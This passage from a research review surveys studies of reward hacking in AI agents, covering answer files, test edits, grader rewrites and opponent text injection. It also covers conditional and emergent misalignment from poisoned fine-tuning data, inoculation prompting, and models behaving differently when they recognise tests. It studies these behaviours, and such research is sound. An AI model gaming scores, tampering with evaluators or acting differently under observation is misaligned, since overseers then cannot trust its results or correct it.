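The definition of hacking probably accounts for some of the difference between tasks. In the coin-flip task, agents often used the test labels to choose between programs, although their instructions allowed them to use the labels only through the official scoring script. The judges did not count this as hacking if the submitted program contained no leak and did no better than chance on the hidden data.

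The definition may have inflated the rate for the other two tasks. Using a group's past average is a normal method when future data will come from the same groups, and in half the runs the instructions gave no warning against it. An agent could also exploit the near-copies unknowingly, by choosing a method that predicts each row from the most similar ones. Still, agents often recognised what they were doing. In 59 percent of the 681 runs in which both judges found reward hacking, the agent's notes identified the shortcut or questioned its validity.

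Agents also hacked less often when they had more data, in 70.7 percent of runs with 100 rows, 52.7 percent with 10,000 and 47.9 percent with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a larger table makes the honest solution easier to find. This is plausible because the smallest versions of the first two tasks contain only 20 distinct groups or sets of near-copies, too few to estimate the effects of 50 features well. But the same reasoning applies to the grouped data, where the hack rate did not fall as the table grew.

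For the coin flips, a larger table makes the shortcut harder, as well as changing the difficulty of honest work. With 20 test labels, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a few dozen attempts will usually produce an impressive score. With 20,000 labels, the standard deviation is only about a third of a point.

ImpossibleBench is an extreme case of difficulty, because no honest solution can pass its tests. After researchers changed one expected answer in each problem, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench problems, which involve changes to large software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems, which mostly involve a single function. Impossibility alone therefore does not determine how often a model cheats. The size of the projects may matter, but the agents also had more tools for the SWE-bench problems.

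Giving agents an honest way to stop can greatly reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty SWE-bench problem for a human. On problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's hack rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Like rats given a second lever, agents often took an alternative when they had one. But flagging also ended the run, so part of the reduction may have occurred because agents that flagged a problem early had no further chance to cheat.

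### What the instructions say

Instructions can have a very large effect on how often models cheat. With a loose prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. The rate fell to 1 percent with the strictest prompt, which instructed it to stop and explain if a test conflicted with the specification, and not to shape its code to pass the test. With the same prompt, o3 cheated on 33 percent, compared with more than 85 percent under the loose prompts. Every prompt, including the loosest, prohibited modifying the tests.

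The strict prompt both forbade the shortcut and gave the agent something else to do, so the result does not isolate the effect of the prohibition. The prompt was also much less effective in larger projects. On SWE-bench, replacing a loose prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate of reward hacking only from 66 to 54 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that a better score did not count if it seemed to depend on leaked information, duplicates, overlapping groups or another flaw in the test. The table shows the percentage of runs that the judges classified as hacking.

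| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| All agents | 60.2 | 54.0 |

The rule lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points overall (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 9.5). Much of this reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while the other six agents' rates fell by about 3 points on average. DeepSeek's increase was not statistically significant. The rule's effect therefore depended strongly on the model, an interaction in the sense used for the children's cheating tests.

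The researchers also compared 552 pairs of runs in which the same model worked on the same data with and without the rule. In 55 pairs the agent hacked only without the rule, and in 27 only with it. The rule is unlikely to have caused most of those 27, so chance must have a large effect on what an agent does in a single run.

Among the pairs that hacked both times, the rule raised the share of agents that explicitly called their method invalid from 9.7 to 26.5 percent, but those agents still submitted the invalid solution. In a smaller test, asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't help either. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the hack rate was 55.6 percent without the labels and 56.3 percent with them.

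Banning particular methods may reduce cheating more than asking generally for valid results, but the evidence is weak. In a preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues had agents train a small language model to do well on a coding test. The agents cheated in none of four runs under the original rules, which banned training on the test data, and in four of five runs after the researchers removed the bans. The runs also differed in time limits and in which model the agents trained.

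METR added different sentences to one of its tasks and ran o3 20 times with each version. Rogero reprints the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |

All of these differences could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent figure, for instance, is 19 of 20 runs, compared with 16 of 20. The test is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it rules out a reduction as large as GPT-5's on the LiveCodeBench problems.

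Newer models also respond differently to the same kind of warning. On Anthropic's impossible coding problems, an instruction against hacking lowered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate from 37.5 to 20 percent and Opus 4.6's from 45 to 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks with a graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24 to 31.6 percent.

In TextArena, all five models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade hacking. Even the explicit ban did not eliminate hacking.

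### Threats and high stakes

Roth and colleagues varied the pressure on the agent with three kinds of prompt. The mildest told the agent to win the game. A stronger one promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and the strongest added that another model would replace the agent if it failed or played too slowly. Changing the prompt had little effect on hacking, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under greater pressure.

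The stronger prompts also told the agent to win in few turns and threatened punishment for mistakes. That threat may have made some models more cautious, which would hide any increase in reward hacking caused by the pressure. Describing the opponent in a two-player game as very weak or as a cutting-edge model also made little difference.

In preliminary trials, Prasad and colleagues told agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration, or gave them impossible targets and less computing time. They saw no clear cheating. But the agents hadn't cheated on that task without pressure either, and there were only a few runs, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

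Appealing to the importance of honest work did little to reduce o3's plans to cheat. METR told the model that its program would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 16 without the message. METR notes that o3 might have recognised the story as contrived and could behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

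Task difficulty seems to affect reward hacking more than threats do, possibly because a harder game lowers the chance of winning honestly and so increases the advantage of cheating, while a threat does not change that chance. The finding resembles Robins's result that heroin use did not rise with exposure to combat, but the comparison is limited because combat is a real danger, while a threat in a prompt may be just more text to a model.

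### What has already happened in the session

An agent's context (the text it can draw on) grows during a session to include its earlier actions and their results. Zhong and colleagues compared agents allowed only one submission with agents allowed several, with feedback after each failure. On average, the extra attempts raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench problems from 80 to 83 percent and the hack rate on problems with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent. Repeated failure may make a model more inclined to cheat, but extra attempts also give it more opportunities to do so.

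Roth and colleagues make the stronger claim that hacking is "addictive". They had GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games, and ran 20 such sessions with each model. The models often took several games to find the answer file, but once they had hacked, they almost always hacked again, at a much higher rate than they did overall.

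We would expect a higher hack rate after a hack even if hacking had no effect on an agent's willingness to hack again. Suppose an agent plays ten games, has a 10 percent chance of finding the file in each, and uses it in every game from then on. Its hack rate is 100 percent in games that follow a hack, and about 41 percent across all ten games. Its willingness to use the file never changes, so the difference arises entirely because the agent knows where the file is after the first hack.

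The experiment with the six versions of Wordle suggests that knowing where a shortcut is can be enough for a model to take it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened the file when the prompt gave its location, although they had not hacked before in that session. In the ten-game setup, where they had to find the file themselves, neither model hacked.

A better test would control what an agent knows at the start of a new session, comparing agents that know about the file from having used it with agents that have only been told about it. Restarting with an empty context would reveal little, because the parameters have not changed and the agent should behave as it did in its first game. The following table shows what each explanation predicts for the next game.

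| What the agent has in its context | If only knowledge matters | If hacking makes further hacking more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier games | Same rate as in a first game | Same rate as in a first game |
| A note saying where the file is | High | Higher than in a first game, but lower than after a hack |
| A record of a game in which it used the file | Just as high | Highest |
| The same record, but the file has moved | Same rate as for an agent told that such files exist | Higher than for an agent told that such files exist |

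The note should not sound like permission, and the agents' earlier games should otherwise be as similar as possible. If agents that have hacked still hack more than those that have only read the note, their own past actions must be influencing them. A language model tends to continue the pattern of the text in its context, so this would not be surprising. It would still be an effect of the situation, because it would disappear with the context.

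Even that result would not show dependence, because in these games reading the file carried no penalty and kept producing the right answer. As in the tests for compulsive cocaine use in rats, an experimenter could penalise an agent for opening the file, or fill it with wrong answers, and see whether the agent kept opening it.

Repetition also makes hack rates harder to compare. Roth and colleagues count a session as a hack if the agent hacks in any of its games. An agent with an independent 10 percent chance of hacking in each game would have a hack rate of 10 percent in sessions of one game, 27 percent in sessions of three and 65 percent in sessions of ten.

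### Tampering with the evaluator

Reading an answer file or exploiting duplicate rows doesn't change the scoring process, so neither is reward tampering. Many of the experiments on difficulty, instructions and pressure therefore provide little evidence about tampering, which may respond differently to these factors.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured reward hacking in agents that improved programs for assessing credit risk, classifying images and recognising the sentiment of sentences. The script that calculated the score was in the same folder, where the agents could edit it. Nothing in the prompt suggested editing the script, but the agents tampered with the scoring in about 50 percent of runs. None of the logged runs showed an agent training on the test data.

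When the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy of the script, successful tampering fell to zero and the median running time increased by 25 to 31 percent. Edits to the agent's copy no longer affected the official score, so the drop in successful tampering does not show that the agents became less inclined to tamper.

The 50 percent figure is also hard to generalise. It comes from two small, older language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, each of which powered equal numbers of two types of agent. The rate was 50 percent for both models, so one type of agent may have tampered every time and the other never. Any change to the scoring script counted as an attempt, so a weak model that rewrote the file by mistake would also be counted.

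Larger models tamper with scoring code, sometimes in elaborate ways. METR describes runs in which o3 replaced a grading function with one that always reported success, and redefined "equals" so that any answer matched the correct one. Zhong and colleagues found large differences in how models cheated on SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated by editing the tests in more than 79 percent of cases, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Making the tests read-only was therefore especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1.

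There is still little evidence on what raises or lowers tampering in capable models. These studies show that access to the scoring code matters, but none measured how difficulty or pressure affects tampering separately from other shortcuts.

### Twelve features compared in one study

Most of these experiments changed one or two features of a task. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 at once in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They tested 23 language models in 11 invented workplace scenarios and collected 628,653 samples. A program chose each sample's features at random and independently of one another, so the researchers could estimate each feature's effect.

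The scenarios measured "unsanctioned" acts, a much broader category than reward hacking, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting down the AI or marking a security alert as spam. In one scenario, the agent reviewed transcripts in which other agents had cheated, and the unsanctioned act was to recommend releasing the model anyway. None of the scenarios measured how often an agent games its own score.

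The researchers expressed the effects as odds ratios. Their statistical model was

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Adding to the exponent multiplies the odds. A feature with an odds ratio of 2 raises a probability of 1 percent to about 2, 33 percent to 50, and 96 percent to about 98.

Six of the features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, a threat to replace the agent, human review of its actions, and whether the act would succeed. The other six included instructions about acting independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the date.

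To compare the two sets, the researchers calculated how much each improved the model's predictions, both alone and when added to the other set. Suppose the strategic features improve the fit by 60 units alone, the others by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic features then add 60 units when they come first and 50 when they come second. The average is 55 units, so their share is 55 percent of the total. For most of the models tested, the strategic features' share was between 30 and 70 percent, and overall the two sets mattered about equally.

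The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to act against human wishes, and telling it how independently to act. When the first two had a large effect, they nearly always increased unsanctioned acts. Threats had less consistent effects, which fits their small influence in TextArena.

Some of the effect of goals comes from an unclear definition of misbehaviour. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to send an email opposing an urgent purchase, and the researchers counted not sending it as unsanctioned. Many agents had asked for clarification first, which could be sensible. When the researchers removed this and three other ambiguous scenarios, the effects of goals and conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

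Whether an act would achieve its purpose made little difference to whether the models did it. For example, hiding a message was pointless if its recipient would hear the information at a meeting later that day. An agent that plans for results should care about this, so the finding is some evidence that the models were responding to more obvious features of the story. It fits a learned habit better than a plan. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that the details showing whether an act would work were often less prominent than the goal conflicts, which could fill several paragraphs, and that they don't know whether the models noticed them.

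The label on the section where the agent wrote its reasoning had one of the smallest effects. Most labels made no difference, but the most capable models behaved slightly differently when the label was "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING". Published safety tests have often used that label, so the models may have learned to associate it with being tested.

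## Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts after training

Fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour depend on small details of a prompt much more strongly than Järviniemi and colleagues observed with their labels. A model may answer ordinary questions harmlessly but give harmful answers when the same questions resemble something in its training.

The best-studied cases begin with training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure Python code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread to other kinds of bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. They usually measure it by asking the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and having another language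 model judge whether each answer is misaligned, for example by recommending something harmful. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

### Poisoned recipes and insecure code

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether common ways of preventing or correcting this effect remove it or only hide it. One way is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. To test this, they generated recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes, and put something dangerous in every fish or seafood recipe, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisoned, then asked the models eight open questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea.

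With 20 percent poisoned recipes in the training mixture, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These are some of the clearest cases, and the exact rates are uncertain because each question had only about 100 answers. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10 percent poisoned recipes, so the mixture had not fully confined its misalignment to questions about the sea.

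The effect was larger with insecure code. This time the good examples were ordinary helpful conversations, and the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
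| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Mixing a small share of ordinary conversation into the training data made GPT-4o look safe on the standard questions, even when nine tenths of the examples were insecure code. It had little effect on the answers under the coding prompt, which showed the same broad misalignment as in the original experiment and were not about code.

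Misaligned answers to individual questions did not always become more common as the share of insecure code in the training data rose. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, for example, the rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt sometimes fell. The researchers trained six copies of the model at several of the shares to check that this was not chance.

### Correction afterwards, compared with renewal

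Developers can also fine-tune a model on good examples after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, about 0.1 percent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41 percent with the coding prompt. The rate for GPT-4o before this training was zero.

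The 0.41 percent rate is much weaker evidence of hidden misbehaviour than the mixtures provide. Three copies of the model each answered eight questions 100 times, so the rate represents only about ten answers out of 2,400. The corrective training had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour in both settings.

Only training followed by correction has the same sequence as renewal, in which rats' lever pressing returns after extinction in a different chamber. When the training data mixed good and bad examples, the model saw both during the same period, which is more like learning from the start that a lever works in one chamber and not in another.

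In a stronger parallel, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave it safety training with chat-like prompts.

| | Behaviour learned in | Corrected in | Tested in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | First chamber | Second chamber | First chamber | Pressing returned to its earlier level |
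| GPT-4o | Coding tasks | Conversation | Questions with a coding prompt | 0.41% of answers misaligned |
| Anthropic's model | Coding tasks | Conversation | Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | Up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests |

The misalignment of Anthropic's model disappeared in conversation. Correction in one setting can therefore leave misbehaviour largely intact in another, as it did in the rats, but the GPT-4o result shows that this does not always happen. When misbehaviour returned, the rats repeated the act the experimenters had rewarded, whereas the models gave kinds of answers that had never appeared in their training.

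Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular features of the prompt. Correcting the model with ordinary conversation may reverse the general shift without fully undoing the tendencies tied to the prompt. This resembles a learner that treats extinction as a new state and keeps the value it learned in the old one, though the experiments measured only the models' answers and did not look for such a mechanism.

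### Prompts that declare the behaviour acceptable

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to limit the damage when developers cannot keep bad examples out of training. They add an instruction requesting or permitting the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it before release. Because the instruction already makes the bad response likely, training needs to change the model's general tendencies less. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

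The model may learn to misbehave whenever it is given an instruction similar to the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation). Misaligned answers returned when the system prompt was an instruction to be truth-seeking, or to be direct and honest. The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

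In another experiment, 90 of the training examples asked for an unusual answer format and gave personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. When users later asked for that format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced that rate to almost nothing in nine of ten copies. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate in those nine rose to nearly 100 percent, far above the rate without inoculation.

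Other instructions also worked as cues, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies of the model never named Hitler and others did so 90 percent of the time. The copies differed only in the random choices made during training, so testing one copy could easily mislead. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the persona came back only under instructions very close to the one used in training.

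Training a model on its own outputs had milder effects than training it on another model's. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the instruction still in place. They discarded every response containing a word that began with "a", so that the training would change the model at all. When the test included the same instruction, 11.6 percent of the model's answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on answers written by Qwen3-32B. Instructions similar or opposite to it no longer had any effect. Using the model's own outputs also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

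Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's reasoning and answers, rather than the answers alone, also reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 6.3 to 3.1 percent. The other model usually reasoned that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have given DeepSeek-V3.1 a harmless explanation for the wrong answers it was learning to give.

Ordinary questions may not reveal what was in the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 970 examples. The share of examples that showed reward hacking under an inoculation prompt ranged from none to all. With an ordinary assistant prompt, every copy gave misaligned answers between 3.2 and 5.9 percent of the time, so a tester could not have distinguished a copy trained only on reward hacking from one trained on none.

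### Models trained by reinforcement learning to hack

Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and neither poisoned recipes nor insecure code is reward tampering. Their results show that misbehaviour can depend on cues from training, but provide little evidence about whether models that learn to game a score become misaligned in the same way.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by ending the program early or returning the expected answers, and the system prompt included hints about these shortcuts. Once the model had learned to cheat in nearly every attempt, it also did worse on separate misalignment tests, including one in which it could blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. When Jose and Stastny stated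 in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

The researchers also tried teaching the model beforehand that reward hacking was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and kept to that view in debate. But after it had learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. The model's stated view of hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how learning to hack would affect it.

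Other results are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families on coding tasks with three planted shortcuts. The models usually learned to hack, but their wider misalignment varied a great deal. One Olmo model fabricated a rule violation by a human colleague in 65 percent of runs of a scenario where this would expand the model's role, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 percent of the standard questions. A comparison model that had no chance to hack also became more misaligned, so hacking did not cause all of the misalignment.

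Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation, and misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts on two of their tests. But they ran each prompt only once, with a training setting that may itself have limited misalignment. Jose and Stastny ran each condition several times, so their result is stronger evidence that inoculation can work.

The most direct evidence on reward tampering comes from the arithmetic puzzles in which a model could rewrite the code that checked its answer. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the training prompt that pointed to the loophole, and two Qwen models exploited the loophole in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the sentence, hacking almost disappeared. They present this as a success because the tendency had not become general, but it is also an example of tampering that depends on a cue. The models could still tamper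 with the code, and a tester who used only the prompt without the sentence would have seen almost no tampering.

Reducing the share of training tasks that reward cheating may offer little protection in reinforcement learning. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with stated rules, such as a limit on the use of a paid service. In only a quarter of the tasks, breaking the rule earned more than any honest strategy. After 128 updates, the model broke the rule profitably in 97.9 percent of attempts on one kind of task.

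Shen also found that correction can carry over to new settings. A model penalised for breaking rules about resources was then tested on unfamiliar tasks with rules about evidence and approval. It completed 89.1 percent of them safely, compared with 53.1 percent for a model trained only on the task reward. Unlike safety training confined to conversation, the penalty applied while the model was doing work that gave it an incentive to break rules. This may be why the correction transferred better, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

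### Recognising a test

Prompts that suggest a situation is not real can increase misbehaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that had learned an invented word for a quarantined environment and were then trained on risky advice. They gave misaligned answers to 21 percent of questions under an ordinary prompt, but to 43 percent when the prompt placed them in "simulation" mode and 38 percent in "sandbox" mode. Before the training on risky advice, none of these prompts produced misaligned answers to those questions. A tester who uses such words could therefore see more misbehaviour than users would.

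The more common worry is that models behave better when they recognise that they are probably being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not show whether the model recognised the test while doing the task. Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

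Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the last two methods in six models with publicly available parameters. To measure internal recognition, they took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the setting looked like real use or a test. They recorded a(x), the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at the end of prompt x, and calculated

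v = average over the pairs of [a(real use) − a(test)]

score of x = a(x) · v / |v|

A lower score means the activity is more like that produced by the test prompts. The researchers applied this score to questions from an honesty test and to messages from real users. Given one of each, a score taken from the best layer of the network ranked the pair correctly more than 70 percent of the time in every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But honesty questions differ from users' messages in topic, style and length, which could account for some of this success.

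The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge found at least a weak hint of it in 0.17 to 6.1 percent of answers to the honesty test, and clear awareness in no more than 0.2 percent. The internal score barely predicted which answers contained a hint. But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the test side, it usually mentioned tests more, by as much as 1.5 points on the judge's three-point scale. The direction is therefore related to talk of testing.

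Some models from leading companies mention being tested more often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so in 10 to 15 percent of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned tests so often. However, these rates depend heavily on the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the publicly available models it examined made almost no mention of being tested when scenarios gave them a chance to act against their users.

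It is also hard to predict which features of a scenario will make a model suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues examined this in three Claude 4.5 models, using the same 12 features as for misconduct. Goal conflicts and threats to the model each changed the odds that a model would mention a test by no more than a factor of about two, although the researchers had expected these features to matter most because the scenarios often discussed them at length. Human oversight and whether a forbidden act would succeed mattered about as much, though both had little effect on misconduct. The researchers concluded that the causes of evaluation awareness may be more complicated and harder to predict than those of misconduct. Evaluation awareness also complicates their findings on misconduct, since a feature could change behaviour partly by making the scenario look like a test.

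### How recognition changes behaviour

Telling a model that it is being tested can make it behave better. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that a note saying the prompt was a test greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models examined. Golechha and colleagues found that similar notes reduced misalignment in a model that had learned to hack, and did so more than instructions to behave well. The notes slightly increased misalignment in a model that had not learned to hack. Both changes were small, and they tested only one model of each kind.

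Researchers can change a model's internal activity instead of telling it whether it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns of activity in Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is evidence that suspecting a test had prevented some misbehaviour, but suppressing these patterns might also have made the model less cautious in general.

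Recognising a test can also make a model more willing to do harm. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that a model may refuse a harmful request because it looks like a safety test, or carry it out because it seems hypothetical. The effect also varies by model. According to *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, telling Claude Opus 4.7 that safety researchers would review its response made it about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the same message made Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely to refuse.

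The kind of test a model infers it is taking may explain some of the variation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests in a safety test 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. A single rate of evaluation awareness would combine these two cases, although one is associated with higher compliance and the other with lower.

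### Whether mentioning a test matters

Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but the mention may not be the cause. An implausible scenario might prompt both the mention and the safer behaviour. Researchers can check this by adding or removing the mention while keeping the scenario the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites two such experiments with different results. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of publicly available reasoning models. The effect may therefore depend on the model or the behaviour.

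Even if a model's remark that it is being tested has no effect on its behaviour, the model may still behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, because it could respond to the scenario directly without writing anything about it. Refusal changed in opposite directions in Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B, and neither model mentioned the test in those runs. Across 32,170 runs in the same study, cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than remarks in the reasoning did.

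In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. Because the researchers had trained the difference into the models, this shows only that such a difference can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing. But *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos also behaved as if it recognised tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, though nobody had trained it to do so for an experiment.

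## How much of the tendency belongs to the model

If a word in the prompt can switch misbehaviour on or off, a single hack rate may be weak evidence about the model. To find out how much of the tendency belongs to the model, testers need to give several models the same varied set of shortcuts. Hack-Verifiable TextArena, the collection of text games with planted shortcuts, does this.

### Twelve models and four kinds of shortcut

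Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model played every game in five sessions of three rounds. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which each model opened a solution file, exploited a bug, read its opponent's instructions or inserted text into what the opponent saw.

| Model | Solution file | Bug | Reading instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
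| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
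| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Average | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

The additive model divides the variation in this table into differences between models, differences between kinds of shortcut, and a remainder that reflects interaction and chance. The total sum of squares adds up the squared differences between each of the 48 rates and the overall mean. Replacing each rate with its model's average gives the part between models. Grok 4.1 Fast averages 11.3 points above the mean, so its four rates contribute 4 × 11.3², or about 510, to that part. Replacing each rate with its column average instead gives the part between kinds of shortcut.

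| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2,206 | 14% |
| Kinds of shortcut | 6,086 | 39% |
| Interaction and chance | 7,229 | 47% |
| Total | 15,521 | 100% |

The number of sessions lets us estimate how much of this is chance. The published rates imply about 55 sessions per model for the solution files, 25 for the bugs and 35 for each of the other two shortcuts. A rate p measured over n sessions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and these variances add up to about 1,700 over the whole table, or 11 percent of the total. About 1,200 of that falls in the last part, which leaves about 6,000 for interaction, so the particular pairing of model and shortcut matters about as much as the kind of shortcut.

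Some models favored particular shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs less than any other model, but it inserted text for its opponent in 31 percent of sessions. No other model did so in more than 6 percent. Grok opened the solution file more than half the time but never inserted text.

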